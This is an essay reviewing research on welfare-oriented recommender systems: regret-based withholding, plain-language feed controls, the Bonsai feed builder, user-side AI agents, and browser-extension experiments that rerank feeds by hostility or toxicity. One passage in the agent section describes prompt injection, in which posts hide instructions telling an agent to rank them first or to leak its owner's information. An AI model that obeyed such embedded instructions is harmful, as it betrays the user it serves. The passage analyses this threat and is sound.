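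The larger problem for user welfare is that these simulators learn to imitate people's choices. AlignUSER shows its model what a real person did, along with some alternatives, has it explain why the person's choice was better and suited them more, and then trains it on those explanations. This builds revealed preference into the simulated user, so if the person watched one more video at midnight, the model learns a good reason for it. To find out whether people would regret a new feed, a company would need to train its simulated users on what people said the next day.

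### When to recommend nothing

A ranking always has a top item, even if every item is bad for the user. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, argue that a recommender should sometimes stay silent or suggest something safer. Their example is a diner who follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and ends up wishing they had gone to the café nearby. The benefit of going to place $k$ is

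$$U_k = V_k - C_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the value of the visit, $C_k$ is the cost of travel in time and money, and $\varepsilon_k$ covers whatever the system can't foresee. They propose two rules for when to recommend:

- Recommend $k$ only if $P(U_k \ge 0) \ge \alpha$, so that the system is sure enough that the trip will be worth making.
- Recommend $k$ only if the expected value of $\max_j U_j - U_k$ is below a limit, so that the user isn't likely to miss something much better.

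The rules were tested on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city. The recommender learned about its users for 59 days, and the results come from day 60.

| Policy | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Recommendations withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| At least 60% sure of a benefit | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
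| Expected regret below a limit | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

The ordinary recommender left 40% of travellers worse off than their own choice would have, and 44% better off. The regret rule cut the share left worse off to 31%. It also closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge. The paper reports two thirds, but its figures don't support that. The regret rule worked best with a loose limit that removed only the worst suggestions. Stricter limits sent people back to their own choices, which were often poor, and a recommender that required at least 90% certainty never recommended anything.

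These are simulated people with invented preferences, and all of them travel by car, so the size of the gains is little guide to any real service. But the idea also applies to feeds, where each item takes up the user's time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a feed that is hard to put down, the user watches ten items on average, for a net benefit of zero. Someone still watching at the fifth item has a 53% chance of still being interested, and by the sixth this has fallen to 47%. A feed that stopped once the chance fell below half would end after five items and leave the user with a net benefit of about 2.2. One that required a 90% chance would stop after the first item, for a benefit of 1.

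Those chances aren't in a platform's logs, but a company could estimate them by asking a random sample of users, the day after a long session, when they would have liked to stop.

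## Instructing the feed in plain language

Surveys cover only what a company thinks to ask, whereas users who give instructions decide what to raise and when. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon proposed that the recommender adjust its suggestions slightly towards the long-term goals users described to it. They also proposed sending users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between, say, politics and sport, with a simple way to enter the division they would prefer.

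Facebook already let people rank particular friends' posts higher, but Vendrov and Nixon observed that creating and managing such preferences took so much thought that "almost nobody uses them". Language models make it easier for people to ask for the feed they want. For example, a person can request fewer disaster videos without losing the local newspaper. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that this request is easier to say than to set in a menu.

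### What people can now tell a feed

Instagram began testing a tool called Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, and has since extended it to the Explore page and the main feed, according to Social Media Today. The tool shows users a list of topics that Instagram has inferred from their activity and lets them change the list. Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces an explanation from inside Instagram that language models can now take a cluster of posts with similar vectors and describe it in words, such as "men's fashion".

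Users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been jokingly writing posts that began "Dear Threads algo", and in December 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a test that would make such requests work (Leech, 2026, *How to train your algorithm*). A "Dear Algo" post changes its author's feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change, according to Digital Watch's *Threads users can now personalise algorithms with Dear Algo feature*. Because the requests are public, people are unlikely to make the most personal ones, such as asking to see fewer pregnancy posts. A later feature, Your Algo, accepts private requests.

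Facebook followed in October 2026. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a page where users can add and manage topics. When they tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask why, and they can answer in their own words.

| Control | What the user can say | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Changes to a list of topics | A standing list |
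| Threads, Dear Algo | A public request for more or less of something | Three days |
| Threads, Your Algo | The same request, made privately | One day to one week, as the user chooses |
| Facebook, Your algorithm | Topics, and free text about what to show more or less of | Starts within the session; Meta gives no end date |

X and YouTube have similar tools that work through a chatbot, according to Tubefilter.

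These controls let users influence the ranking but not determine it. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, notes that Facebook's ranking systems still decide which posts appear. TikTok offers topic sliders and keyword filters, but says that turning a topic down does not eliminate it.

Most of these requests are also about topics, whereas Vendrov and Nixon wanted people to describe goals. Someone who wants to get fit can ask for more exercise videos and then spend three hours on the sofa watching them. A recommender that served the goal might show one short workout at seven in the morning and nothing else. The company would also have to find out whether the user had exercised, and no feed control includes that question.

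### From a sentence to a ranking

Meta describes how its tools work only in outline, but El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, document a complete system. They built it for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. A user's description goes through four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads the description and suggests sources, such as accounts, existing feeds and search terms, along with rules about content. Each rule has a strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never shown". The user can edit everything.
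2. The system collects posts from those sources. It starts with up to 100 posts from each source over the past 96 hours and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. GPT-4o compares each post with the rules and gives it a relevance score from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, posts that the rules don't cover get 3 or 4, and the system drops any post that scores 0.
4. The system orders the remaining posts by a mixture of relevance, recency and popularity. The user picks the mixture.

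The last stage can reintroduce engagement. Bonsai calculates popularity as likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies. With no reposts, an argument with 10 likes and 60 replies scores 130, while a friendly update with 60 likes and 5 replies scores 70. A user who asks for calm posts but gives popularity a high weight will partly undo the request.

The scoring stage can be very simple. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt that gives a model the user's stated preferences and an article, then asks for the probability that the user would want to read the article.

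Requests for less of something are easier to carry out than requests for more. To show fewer disaster videos, a feed only has to demote or remove some of the posts it has already collected. But if someone who has never watched a pottery video asks for pottery, the usual search, which relies on their history, may return only two pottery videos among 500 candidates. Reranking can only move those two to the top. The system also has to change the search, for example by adding "pottery" as a source, as Bonsai would.

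A commercial feed then has to combine the instruction with its predictions of behaviour. The simplest way is to add a term $c\,m(u,i)$ to the ranking score, as for any other value. Here $m(u,i)$ measures how well the post fits the instruction, from −1 for exactly what the user asked not to see to 1 for exactly what they asked for, and $c$ is the weight the company gives to instructions. Meta says it combines the text with everything it already understands about what people enjoy, but it doesn't say how much the text counts. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, companies often tie their employees' performance measures to engagement, so the people who set these weights may have reasons to keep $c$ low.

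### When she asks for less and then lingers

For example, a woman might write "less distressing news, please". A war report scores 0.60 on predicted behaviour, because she tends to read such reports, and a gardening post scores 0.40. The war report is almost exactly what she asked not to see, so $m$ is −0.9. If $c$ is 0.5, the report's score falls to 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and the gardening post ranks above it.

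She still comes across a war report now and then, further down the feed or because of a model error, and stops to read it. Suppose each reading raises the predicted score for war reports by 0.05. After six readings, the next war report scores 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, which puts it back above the gardening post although she never withdrew her request.

| What the company does | War report at first | After she has lingered six times | When the instruction ends |
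|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the lingering as usual | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Ignores lingering on this topic | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Removes war reports altogether | Not shown | Not shown | 0.60 |

If the company counts the lingering as usual, a temporary request can leave her worse off than if she had never made it. When the request ends, war reports score 0.90, up from 0.60 before she complained, although she might have lingered even more without the request because she would have seen more of them. The company can avoid this without a better model by leaving those visits out of the data it uses to predict her behaviour.

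Trattner points out that people also finish videos that frighten them or whose claims they are checking. She may therefore have lingered on the war news without wanting it, though someone who believes in revealed preference would infer that she does. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, her reflective self may have written the instruction while her impulsive self lingered.

She may even have written the request because she knows she lingers on distressing news. People seldom ask a feed to hide things they find easy to ignore, so her lingering is weak evidence against a request to see less. Requests for more of something are different. If she asks for documentaries and skips every one, a company could reasonably show her fewer after a while.

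An instruction can also go out of date. If the war reaches the city where her brother lives, she may want every report. The company could ask her whether she still wants less distressing news. But if it asks only people whose instructions reduce their time in the app, it will gradually get rid of the instructions that reduce that time the most. Asking everyone on a fixed schedule, or letting each instruction run until a date the user has chosen, would be safer.

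Trattner similarly proposes that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it early. Softer requests to "show less" could still adapt to behaviour, as long as users know that they do. He also wants controls to distinguish between a source, a subject and a style of coverage. The woman might want her local paper's report on a flood but not a stranger's video of people drowning in it, although both count as distressing news.

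### Who uses the controls, and whether they work

The best evidence on how people use plain-language controls comes from a study of Bonsai, but it is limited. El Malki and colleagues recruited 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, who used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds and manually regenerated them 103 times. The median participant loaded a Bonsai feed 68 times a week, though one did so 8 times and another 264.

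Participants asked for much more than topics. In 23 of the 36 feeds they specified a type of content or media, such as links to code, and in 15 they asked the system to remove or reduce something. One participant was pleased to get a colleague's research posts without his political ones, which following or muting an account can't achieve. Another felt free to like and reply to posts without worrying about how this would affect the feed.

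Setting up a feed took little effort. One experienced user said that five minutes with Bonsai gave results that would have taken hours with older tools for building Bluesky feeds, which require users to write rules. Keeping a feed good was harder, and participants fell into three groups:

| What participants did after setting up their first feed | Number |
|---|---|
| Put in considerable work and found it worthwhile | 4 |
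| Made small edits and judged that more work would not pay | 5 |
| Found that the feed fell short, then gave up on it or built another | 6 |

Even among volunteers who received $50 and were interested in the subject, only about a quarter put much effort into customizing their feeds. Ordinary Facebook users would presumably do less.

Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant failed to describe his sense of humour to the system, and another could not define the kind of post that annoyed him. Several suggested they would rather point to examples. A few also felt uncomfortable writing down what they wanted. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to ask when other people had to live through it. A company that relied only on explicit instructions would not learn that this person needed a break from the news.

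Seven annotators judged 60 posts each to check whether the feeds followed their instructions. They rated 70% relevant or better, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. At that rate, a user who reads 100 posts a day would still see about seven they had asked not to see. That is a clear improvement for someone tired of football, but it is too many for someone avoiding images of self-harm.

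The study had no comparison group and did not measure well-being, so its main result is the participants' satisfaction. That is weak evidence that a control works, because people may feel more in control even if it does nothing. TikTok appears to have known this. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the state's complaint describes three experiments in 2023 with Algo Refresh, a button that resets recommendations. In more than 63,000 placements, TikTok allegedly gave users a version that looked normal but did not reset anything, then compared their time in the app and the advertising revenue with those of users who had the working button.

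A placebo test is a good way to separate the effect of a control from the feeling of having one. This case is so bad, if the allegations are true, because TikTok did not tell people who were trying to escape harmful videos that their button might not work. An employee objected at the time that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with the purpose of the feature. The complaint also alleges that the working version lasted for only 200 videos before TikTok started using the old history again. At the earlier estimate of roughly 350 videos an hour, that is about 35 minutes of viewing.

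Teenagers particularly need controls that work, because they talk about their feeds as something that happens to them. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), the researcher Emily Weinstein describes a high-school gamer whose feed was full of games, film clips and advertisements for sports betting and online gambling. A list of topics might not help him much, because he does like games and would have to notice the gambling as a separate thing before he could ask for less of it.

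Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on the five platforms that American teenagers use most. He found nine common types, which vary widely between platforms, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. He also found little understanding of how the platforms label content or how much the tools change what users see. An outside test would not be difficult in principle. Researchers could set up pairs of accounts with the same history, give an instruction on one of each pair, have both linger on the same posts, and count how often the unwanted topic appears over the following month. (A model bill described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* would oblige platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow such instructions, which would make the result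 matter legally.)

### An agent that works for the user

In all the commercial tools, the company that profits from the user's attention also interprets the user's request. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving this job to an agent that belongs to the user, meaning a language model that can take actions, such as opening web pages, without supervision at every step. The agent would collect posts from many sites, compare them with what the user has said they want, and present a single feed. Someone who visits X only for news about AI papers could get the papers directly from the sites that host them, and could follow friends on four networks without opening any of the apps.

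Such a recommender needs four parts:

- a description of the user's preferences that the user can read and correct
- a record of what it has already shown
- a way of finding candidates
- a model that uses the other three to rank them

Today's recommenders learn about posts mainly from people's reactions, so the platform that records the most behaviour makes the best predictions. A language model can read the post instead, so Lazar and colleagues conclude that a small company, or a person with a good enough computer, could run a recommender without logs of other people's behaviour.

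That conclusion may be too strong. They cite a study in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorization, an older method that learns a vector for each user and item from past ratings. Kuaishou and YouTube have moved well beyond that method. A model can also tell what a joke is about more easily than whether people will laugh at it, and the reactions of a thousand earlier readers are good evidence of whether they will. An agent without logs of such reactions might be good at finding research papers and worse at finding entertainment.

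The agent would also need access to the posts. An earlier idea called "middleware" would have let independent companies rank the posts on large platforms. According to Lazar and colleagues, it has largely stalled because platforms refuse to share behavioural data, citing competition and privacy law. An agent wouldn't need the behavioural data, but a platform can still block it from reading the site. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), which calls such agents "Attention Guardians", predicts that the major platforms will do this and identifies a better opportunity on open networks such as Mastodon. Bluesky is open too, and Bonsai shows that an independent feed is feasible there. But most people's friends are not on Bluesky, and an agent can't replace the apps those friends use without access to their posts.

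Cost is a smaller problem, and it is shrinking. If a capable model can read a post for a hundredth of a cent, reading 2,000 posts a day for one person costs 20 cents, or $73 a year. If a much cheaper model first narrows those to 100, the capable model costs less than $4 a year. Lazar and colleagues suggest this two-stage approach, and they expect models as good as today's best to run on personal devices before long. Until then, advertisers might cover the cost if users won't.

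The incentives of the company behind a user-side agent matter more than the agent's cost. The agent holds a written account of the user's goals, worries and weaknesses, which is worth more to an advertiser than a log of likes. Meta already uses conversations with its AI assistant to choose both ads and posts, a practice it scheduled to begin on December 16, 2025 (Meta, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using the assistant. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an assistant steered most of its users to sponsored books. An agent that selects all of someone's news could have much more influence, and the user would have no other feed to compare it with.

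Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that agents could give technology companies a new means of control. They want users to keep tight control of their own profiles and suggest that regulators protect competition between agents. Competition would help most if people could move their profiles from one agent to another, which is easy when the profiles are written in plain words.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which ordinary feeds are not. Anyone can write a post containing hidden instructions to rank it first or to reveal what the agent knows about its owner, and no current model is immune. Lazar and colleagues consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That seems right for an agent that can only rank posts, since the worst outcome is a bad feed, but too relaxed for one that can also send messages or spend money. The proposal doesn't require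 a recommender to have those powers.

### Asking for the wrong thing

An agent that follows its user's instructions exactly will follow them even when the user is wrong. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, a feed built from users' stated wishes removed mostly their opponents' tweets, and one Bonsai participant asked for neutral sources that could lean a little liberal but not conservative. Lazar and colleagues think that worries about filter bubbles are exaggerated, because people can already shut out opposing views and mostly don't. But people made those choices when doing so took hours of muting and unfollowing, and an agent can now do it from a one-sentence instruction.

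On the other hand, having to write the request down may discourage people from asking for an echo chamber. Another Bonsai participant knew that ordinary feeds also gave them one, but said that it "just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". People might well ask for a fairer feed than their clicks would produce. Nobody has yet compared requested and click-based feeds for the same people on a large scale.

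The harder case is a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. A platform might refuse, but an agent built only to follow its user's wishes has no obvious reason to. If the agent's maker adds a list of requests it must refuse, someone other than the user is again deciding what is good for the user, though most people would probably accept that in this case.

Some users could solve part of the problem themselves because they can predict how their wishes will change. A woman in recovery could tell her agent in the morning to block dieting videos and to wait two days before acting on any request to lift the block. If she asked for the videos at midnight, she would get them only if she still wanted them two days later. Under the usual rule of following the latest instruction, the agent would show them at once. But a delay helps only people who see the danger in advance, so it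 would not help someone who has not yet recognised that she is ill.

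## Ranking posts by what they say, and what field experiments found

A plain-language request changes the feed only for users who make one, and most people never will. A platform could instead pick a quality such as hostility or compassion, have a model score every post for it, and use the scores to reorder everyone's feed. In the ranking formula, this is the added term $c_k\,q_k(u,i)$, with $q_k$ estimated from the post's text. Since 2024, researchers have tested this on real people's feeds without the platforms' help. Two large experiments made people feel slightly less hostile towards the other political party, but a third, which removed toxic posts, left people more anxious and depressed.

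### Reordering a feed from outside

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method, which relies on a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. When a participant opens X, the site sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch and sends it to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The browser then displays the posts in a new order based on those scores. The participant can still like, share and reply to them as usual.

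The extension can easily move posts down by holding them back until the user has scrolled far enough. Moving posts up is harder, because the extension can reorder only what the platform has already selected, as with plain-language requests. Researchers can insert posts from elsewhere, such as chosen accounts or other participants' feeds. But a post copied from a stranger's feed may mean little to someone who doesn't know the people in it.

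Older classifiers, such as those for clickbait, each need their own set of hand-labelled examples. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained its classifiers for qualities such as compassion and curiosity on human ratings of comments from several online forums. A classifier trained on poor examples can learn the wrong thing. One meant to detect nuance mostly detected long comments, and Stray and colleagues dropped it from their experiment.

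A language model can work from a written definition instead. A researcher can copy a definition from a psychology paper and have a usable classifier the same day, which makes it practical to rank by dozens of qualities. That ease also makes it tempting to skip checking the classifier's accuracy. One algorithm that Stray and colleagues tested used GPT-4o mini to judge whether both Democrats and Republicans would value a post, and nobody systematically compared the model's judgments with people's.

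### Feeds with adjustable values

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, used this flexibility to build a library of values for X users to choose from. They started with 145 values from six published lists, one of them an earlier version of the list in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. They removed values that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts, leaving 78. A language model marks each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post, and the user decides which values should move posts up or down.

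To test the model, five people labelled posts for 12 of the values. The model agreed with their average answer about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, and its ratings were closer to the average than a single person's typically were. That accuracy is respectable, but when a value is rare, many of the posts the model marks as expressing it can be mistakes. Suppose one post in ten expresses compassion and the model is right 81% of the time about both kinds of post. Out of 1,000 posts, it will correctly mark 81 as compassionate and wrongly mark another 171 as compassionate.

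In interviews with Kolluri and colleagues, 12 people who had used the extension said it made them more aware of the values in their feeds. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the whole library could express what they wanted more precisely than those with only one of the original lists.

A long list of values doesn't show users what they lose by giving one value more weight. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as achievement and caring, opposite each other. In one experiment, a questionnaire about participants' values set the weight of each value in the ranking. In the other, participants adjusted the weights themselves and watched their feed change. Both groups then saw two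 unlabelled versions of their own X feed and picked the one they thought followed their values.

Across the two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the feeds apart. It became harder as they combined more values, although the decline levelled off. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a feed adds up $k$ equally weighted values that vary independently, the correlation between a post's total score and its score on any one of them is

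$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is 1 for a single value, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. Someone who turns up nine values will see only a little more of each, and most of the loss comes with the first few.

The value-based ranking was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.06 over 188 feeds, which means the two rankings put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order. A random shuffle would score about as low, so the evidence that the new order reflects people's chosen values comes from the blind test. That test shows only that people recognised what they had asked for, and neither experiment measured whether reading the feeds left them better off.

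### Turning partisan hostility up and down

The first large field experiment tested a single quality and looked for effects on the reader. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
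- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgment of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About one in ten posts in participants' feeds met that standard before the experiment changed anything.

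The 1,256 participants were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and saw at least some political posts. In the summer of 2024, after three days with unchanged feeds, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

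The table shows the differences from each experiment's control group. All are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

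The effects reverse when the treatment does, which would be unlikely if they were a fluke. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

However, adding a modest number of hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. Each added post may have had a larger effect because it took the reader's own side, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The true gain in warmth from removing hostility could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

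The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. The effect on warmth was still there the day after the experiment ended, but Piccardi and colleagues did not follow participants any further. They argue that a platform would apply the ranking all the time, so the effect wouldn't need to outlast it. That is fair as long as people don't get used to the new feed, which a one-week test can't establish.

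The experiments at Meta had found no such effect. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the changes tested there, such as showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, were too diffuse. A post from the other party can be a thoughtful argument or a string of insults, so showing people more of that party's posts has an unpredictable effect on how much hostility they see, whereas a content score can target hostility directly.

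### Five algorithms on three platforms

For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test with several kinds of content score. Researchers submitted ideas for better rankings, a panel of experts chose three, and the team added two of its own. Most of the five rely on bridging content, though their definitions of it differ.

Under one definition, which concerns tone, the ranking moves up posts that Jigsaw's classifiers score highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other definition concerns the audience. GPT-4o mini estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find a post. A post needed at least 3 from both sides, and the system favoured posts whose lower rating was high. A post with estimated ratings of 5 from Democrats and 1 from Republicans would not qualify,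 but a post with 3 from both would, even though both posts average 3. The Community Notes system on X, which attaches corrections to posts, is also based on approval from people who usually disagree.

| Algorithm | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with a constructive tone | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
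| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

The algorithms ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, through the American presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Averaged over all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), which would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The estimates for the three algorithms without significant effects of their own were in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to show which of the five worked best.

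The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change undoes about two and a half years of growth. They also describe the result as similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 points are all extra warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 comes from people feeling less warmly towards their own. It is debatable whether liking their own party less does anyone good.

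Participants also became more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even the algorithm that added news did not improve participants' knowledge of the news.

The effect on use differed by platform. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why.

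Users reported worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Add News had the largest estimated decline, although it also had the largest estimated improvement in polarization.

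The team offers several possible reasons. News about the other party can be depressing, and posts that contradict what people believe can be unpleasant to read. Both algorithms also inserted posts from accounts participants had not chosen to follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued. Finally, nobody had tested the algorithms on users and improved them first, as a company would have done. This last reason is the most hopeful, because it would mean that much of the fall in reported experience is avoidable. The algorithm that only reordered posts, moving constructive ones up and toxic ones down, reduced polarization without significantly worsening reported experience.

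### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used much of the same software to remove toxic content altogether. Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that scored above 0.33 on Jigsaw's toxicity score. The score predicts what share of people would find a post rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The extension hid toxic content in two of them, and in one of those it also filtered out language that treats people as inferior or outsiders. In the third group it hid nothing, and in the fourth it hid random posts at roughly the rate it hid toxic ones in the first two. The analysis covers 664 people. Over six weeks, toxic content made up 7.75% of what the comparison groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered groups saw.

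With the insults gone, people's combined symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the other groups. They scored 0.7 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point higher on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either kind, about 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points relative to the other groups. The effect was much the same during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025. A smaller, less certain difference (0.13 SD) remained after 12 weeks.

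Hiding posts at random did not significantly change symptoms compared with hiding nothing (−0.08 SD), so missing posts were not the problem in themselves. The toxicity filter's estimated harm was 0.20 SD when compared with the random-hiding group alone. The random filter hid about 6% of content and the toxicity filters about 8%, but a difference that small can hardly explain the result. People with the toxicity filter were also no more likely than the rest to say that their social media had changed, so they were not reacting to a visible intervention.

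### How an insult can carry company

The clearest clue to the cause is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. The researchers think toxic posts also give people a sense of company, which they lose when the posts are filtered out. Suppose a man's cousin swears about a referee, and an old colleague calls a politician an idiot. Both posts might score as toxic, but he also learns from them what people he knows are doing and what they care about. With the filter on, the cousin and the colleague seem to have gone quiet.

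Other results fit this explanation. Symptoms rose by an estimated 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used X, but by only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers than from public figures and organisations. Most of the hidden political posts that clearly took a side supported the user's side, so some people may have lost the sense that others were fighting for their cause.

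The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the harm. The loneliness estimate comes from 171 people in the second round, because the researchers did not ask first-round participants about loneliness at six weeks. When they asked them at 12 weeks, the difference was only 0.07 SD, and combining the two rounds gives 0.21 SD. The comparisons between kinds of users are also not experimental, so people with more friends in their feeds may differ in other ways that make them react badly to a filter.

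The rise in symptoms may not contradict the experiment on partisan hostility, in which people were less angry and sad when hostile posts moved down. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while they were scrolling, and found no lasting effect on emotions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked about symptoms over the previous two weeks, which can depend on whether people feel alone when the browser is closed. The first team also kept the posts in the feed, only lower down, while the second team's filter removed posts entirely.

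The null result on well-being from the five algorithms also doesn't rule out such a harm, because only one of the five pushed toxic posts down. If that one had worsened well-being by 0.15 SD and the other four had done nothing, the average decline across all five would have been about 0.03 SD, which the test could easily have missed.

Whatever the mechanism turns out to be, a platform can't assume that removing content people call harmful will make its users better off. An unpleasant post can still be part of a friendship. A company that measures only how much toxicity it has removed can't tell whether its users' lives have improved, and would have counted this experiment as a complete success.

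Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating. Their experiment measured effects on the people who read the posts, not on those the posts attacked, and other research links online hatred to violence offline. They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, letting users choose their own threshold, or treating posts by peers more leniently than posts by public figures. The experiment tested none of these options. Leniency towards peers would need care, since a teenager's worst abuse may come from classmates.

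### What a browser extension can't test

All three experiments changed feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues argue that the experiments therefore underestimate the effect of changing feeds on every device. They are probably right, but the underestimate is limited because they recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use covered, including every device would raise it from 0.027 to 0.09 SD for someone at that minimum, and to about 0.05 SD for someone at 50%.

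Many participants also dropped out. In the five-algorithm experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension and 3,739 completed the final survey. In the toxicity experiment, 1,394 enrolled and 664 remained in the analysis. Neither team found that dropout rates differed between groups, so comparisons between groups should be fair. But the results come from people who were willing to let researchers alter their feeds for weeks, and they may not react as others would.

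The small effect on polarization could also be partly luck. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the algorithms had any effect, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes luck a less likely explanation.

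The largest unknown is how people who post would respond. A browser extension changes the feeds of only a few thousand scattered readers, so people who post have no reason to notice. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects that if a whole platform changed its ranking, journalists and politicians would write more constructively to reach more people, and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. These changes could make the benefits much larger than those measured in the experiments.

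But writers would also adapt to the classifier's mistakes, as they would to a ranking based on predicted survey answers. Someone who wants to insult a group could phrase the insult as concern. A language model might detect this more often than an older classifier, but nobody has tested one on a large platform where millions of people had a reason to fool it.

### Who chooses the values

Every content score involves a judgment about which posts deserve attention. To find suitable posts for Challenging Stereotypes, the team used GPT-4o to filter out outrage bait, conspiracy theories, strongly partisan framing and excessive pessimism, and set the cut-offs by looking at examples. Most people would accept most of these filters, but a score based on tone doesn't measure whether the tone is justified. An accurate warning about a coming flood could count as pessimistic, and a nineteenth-century newspaper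 campaigning against slavery would have scored very high on moral outrage.

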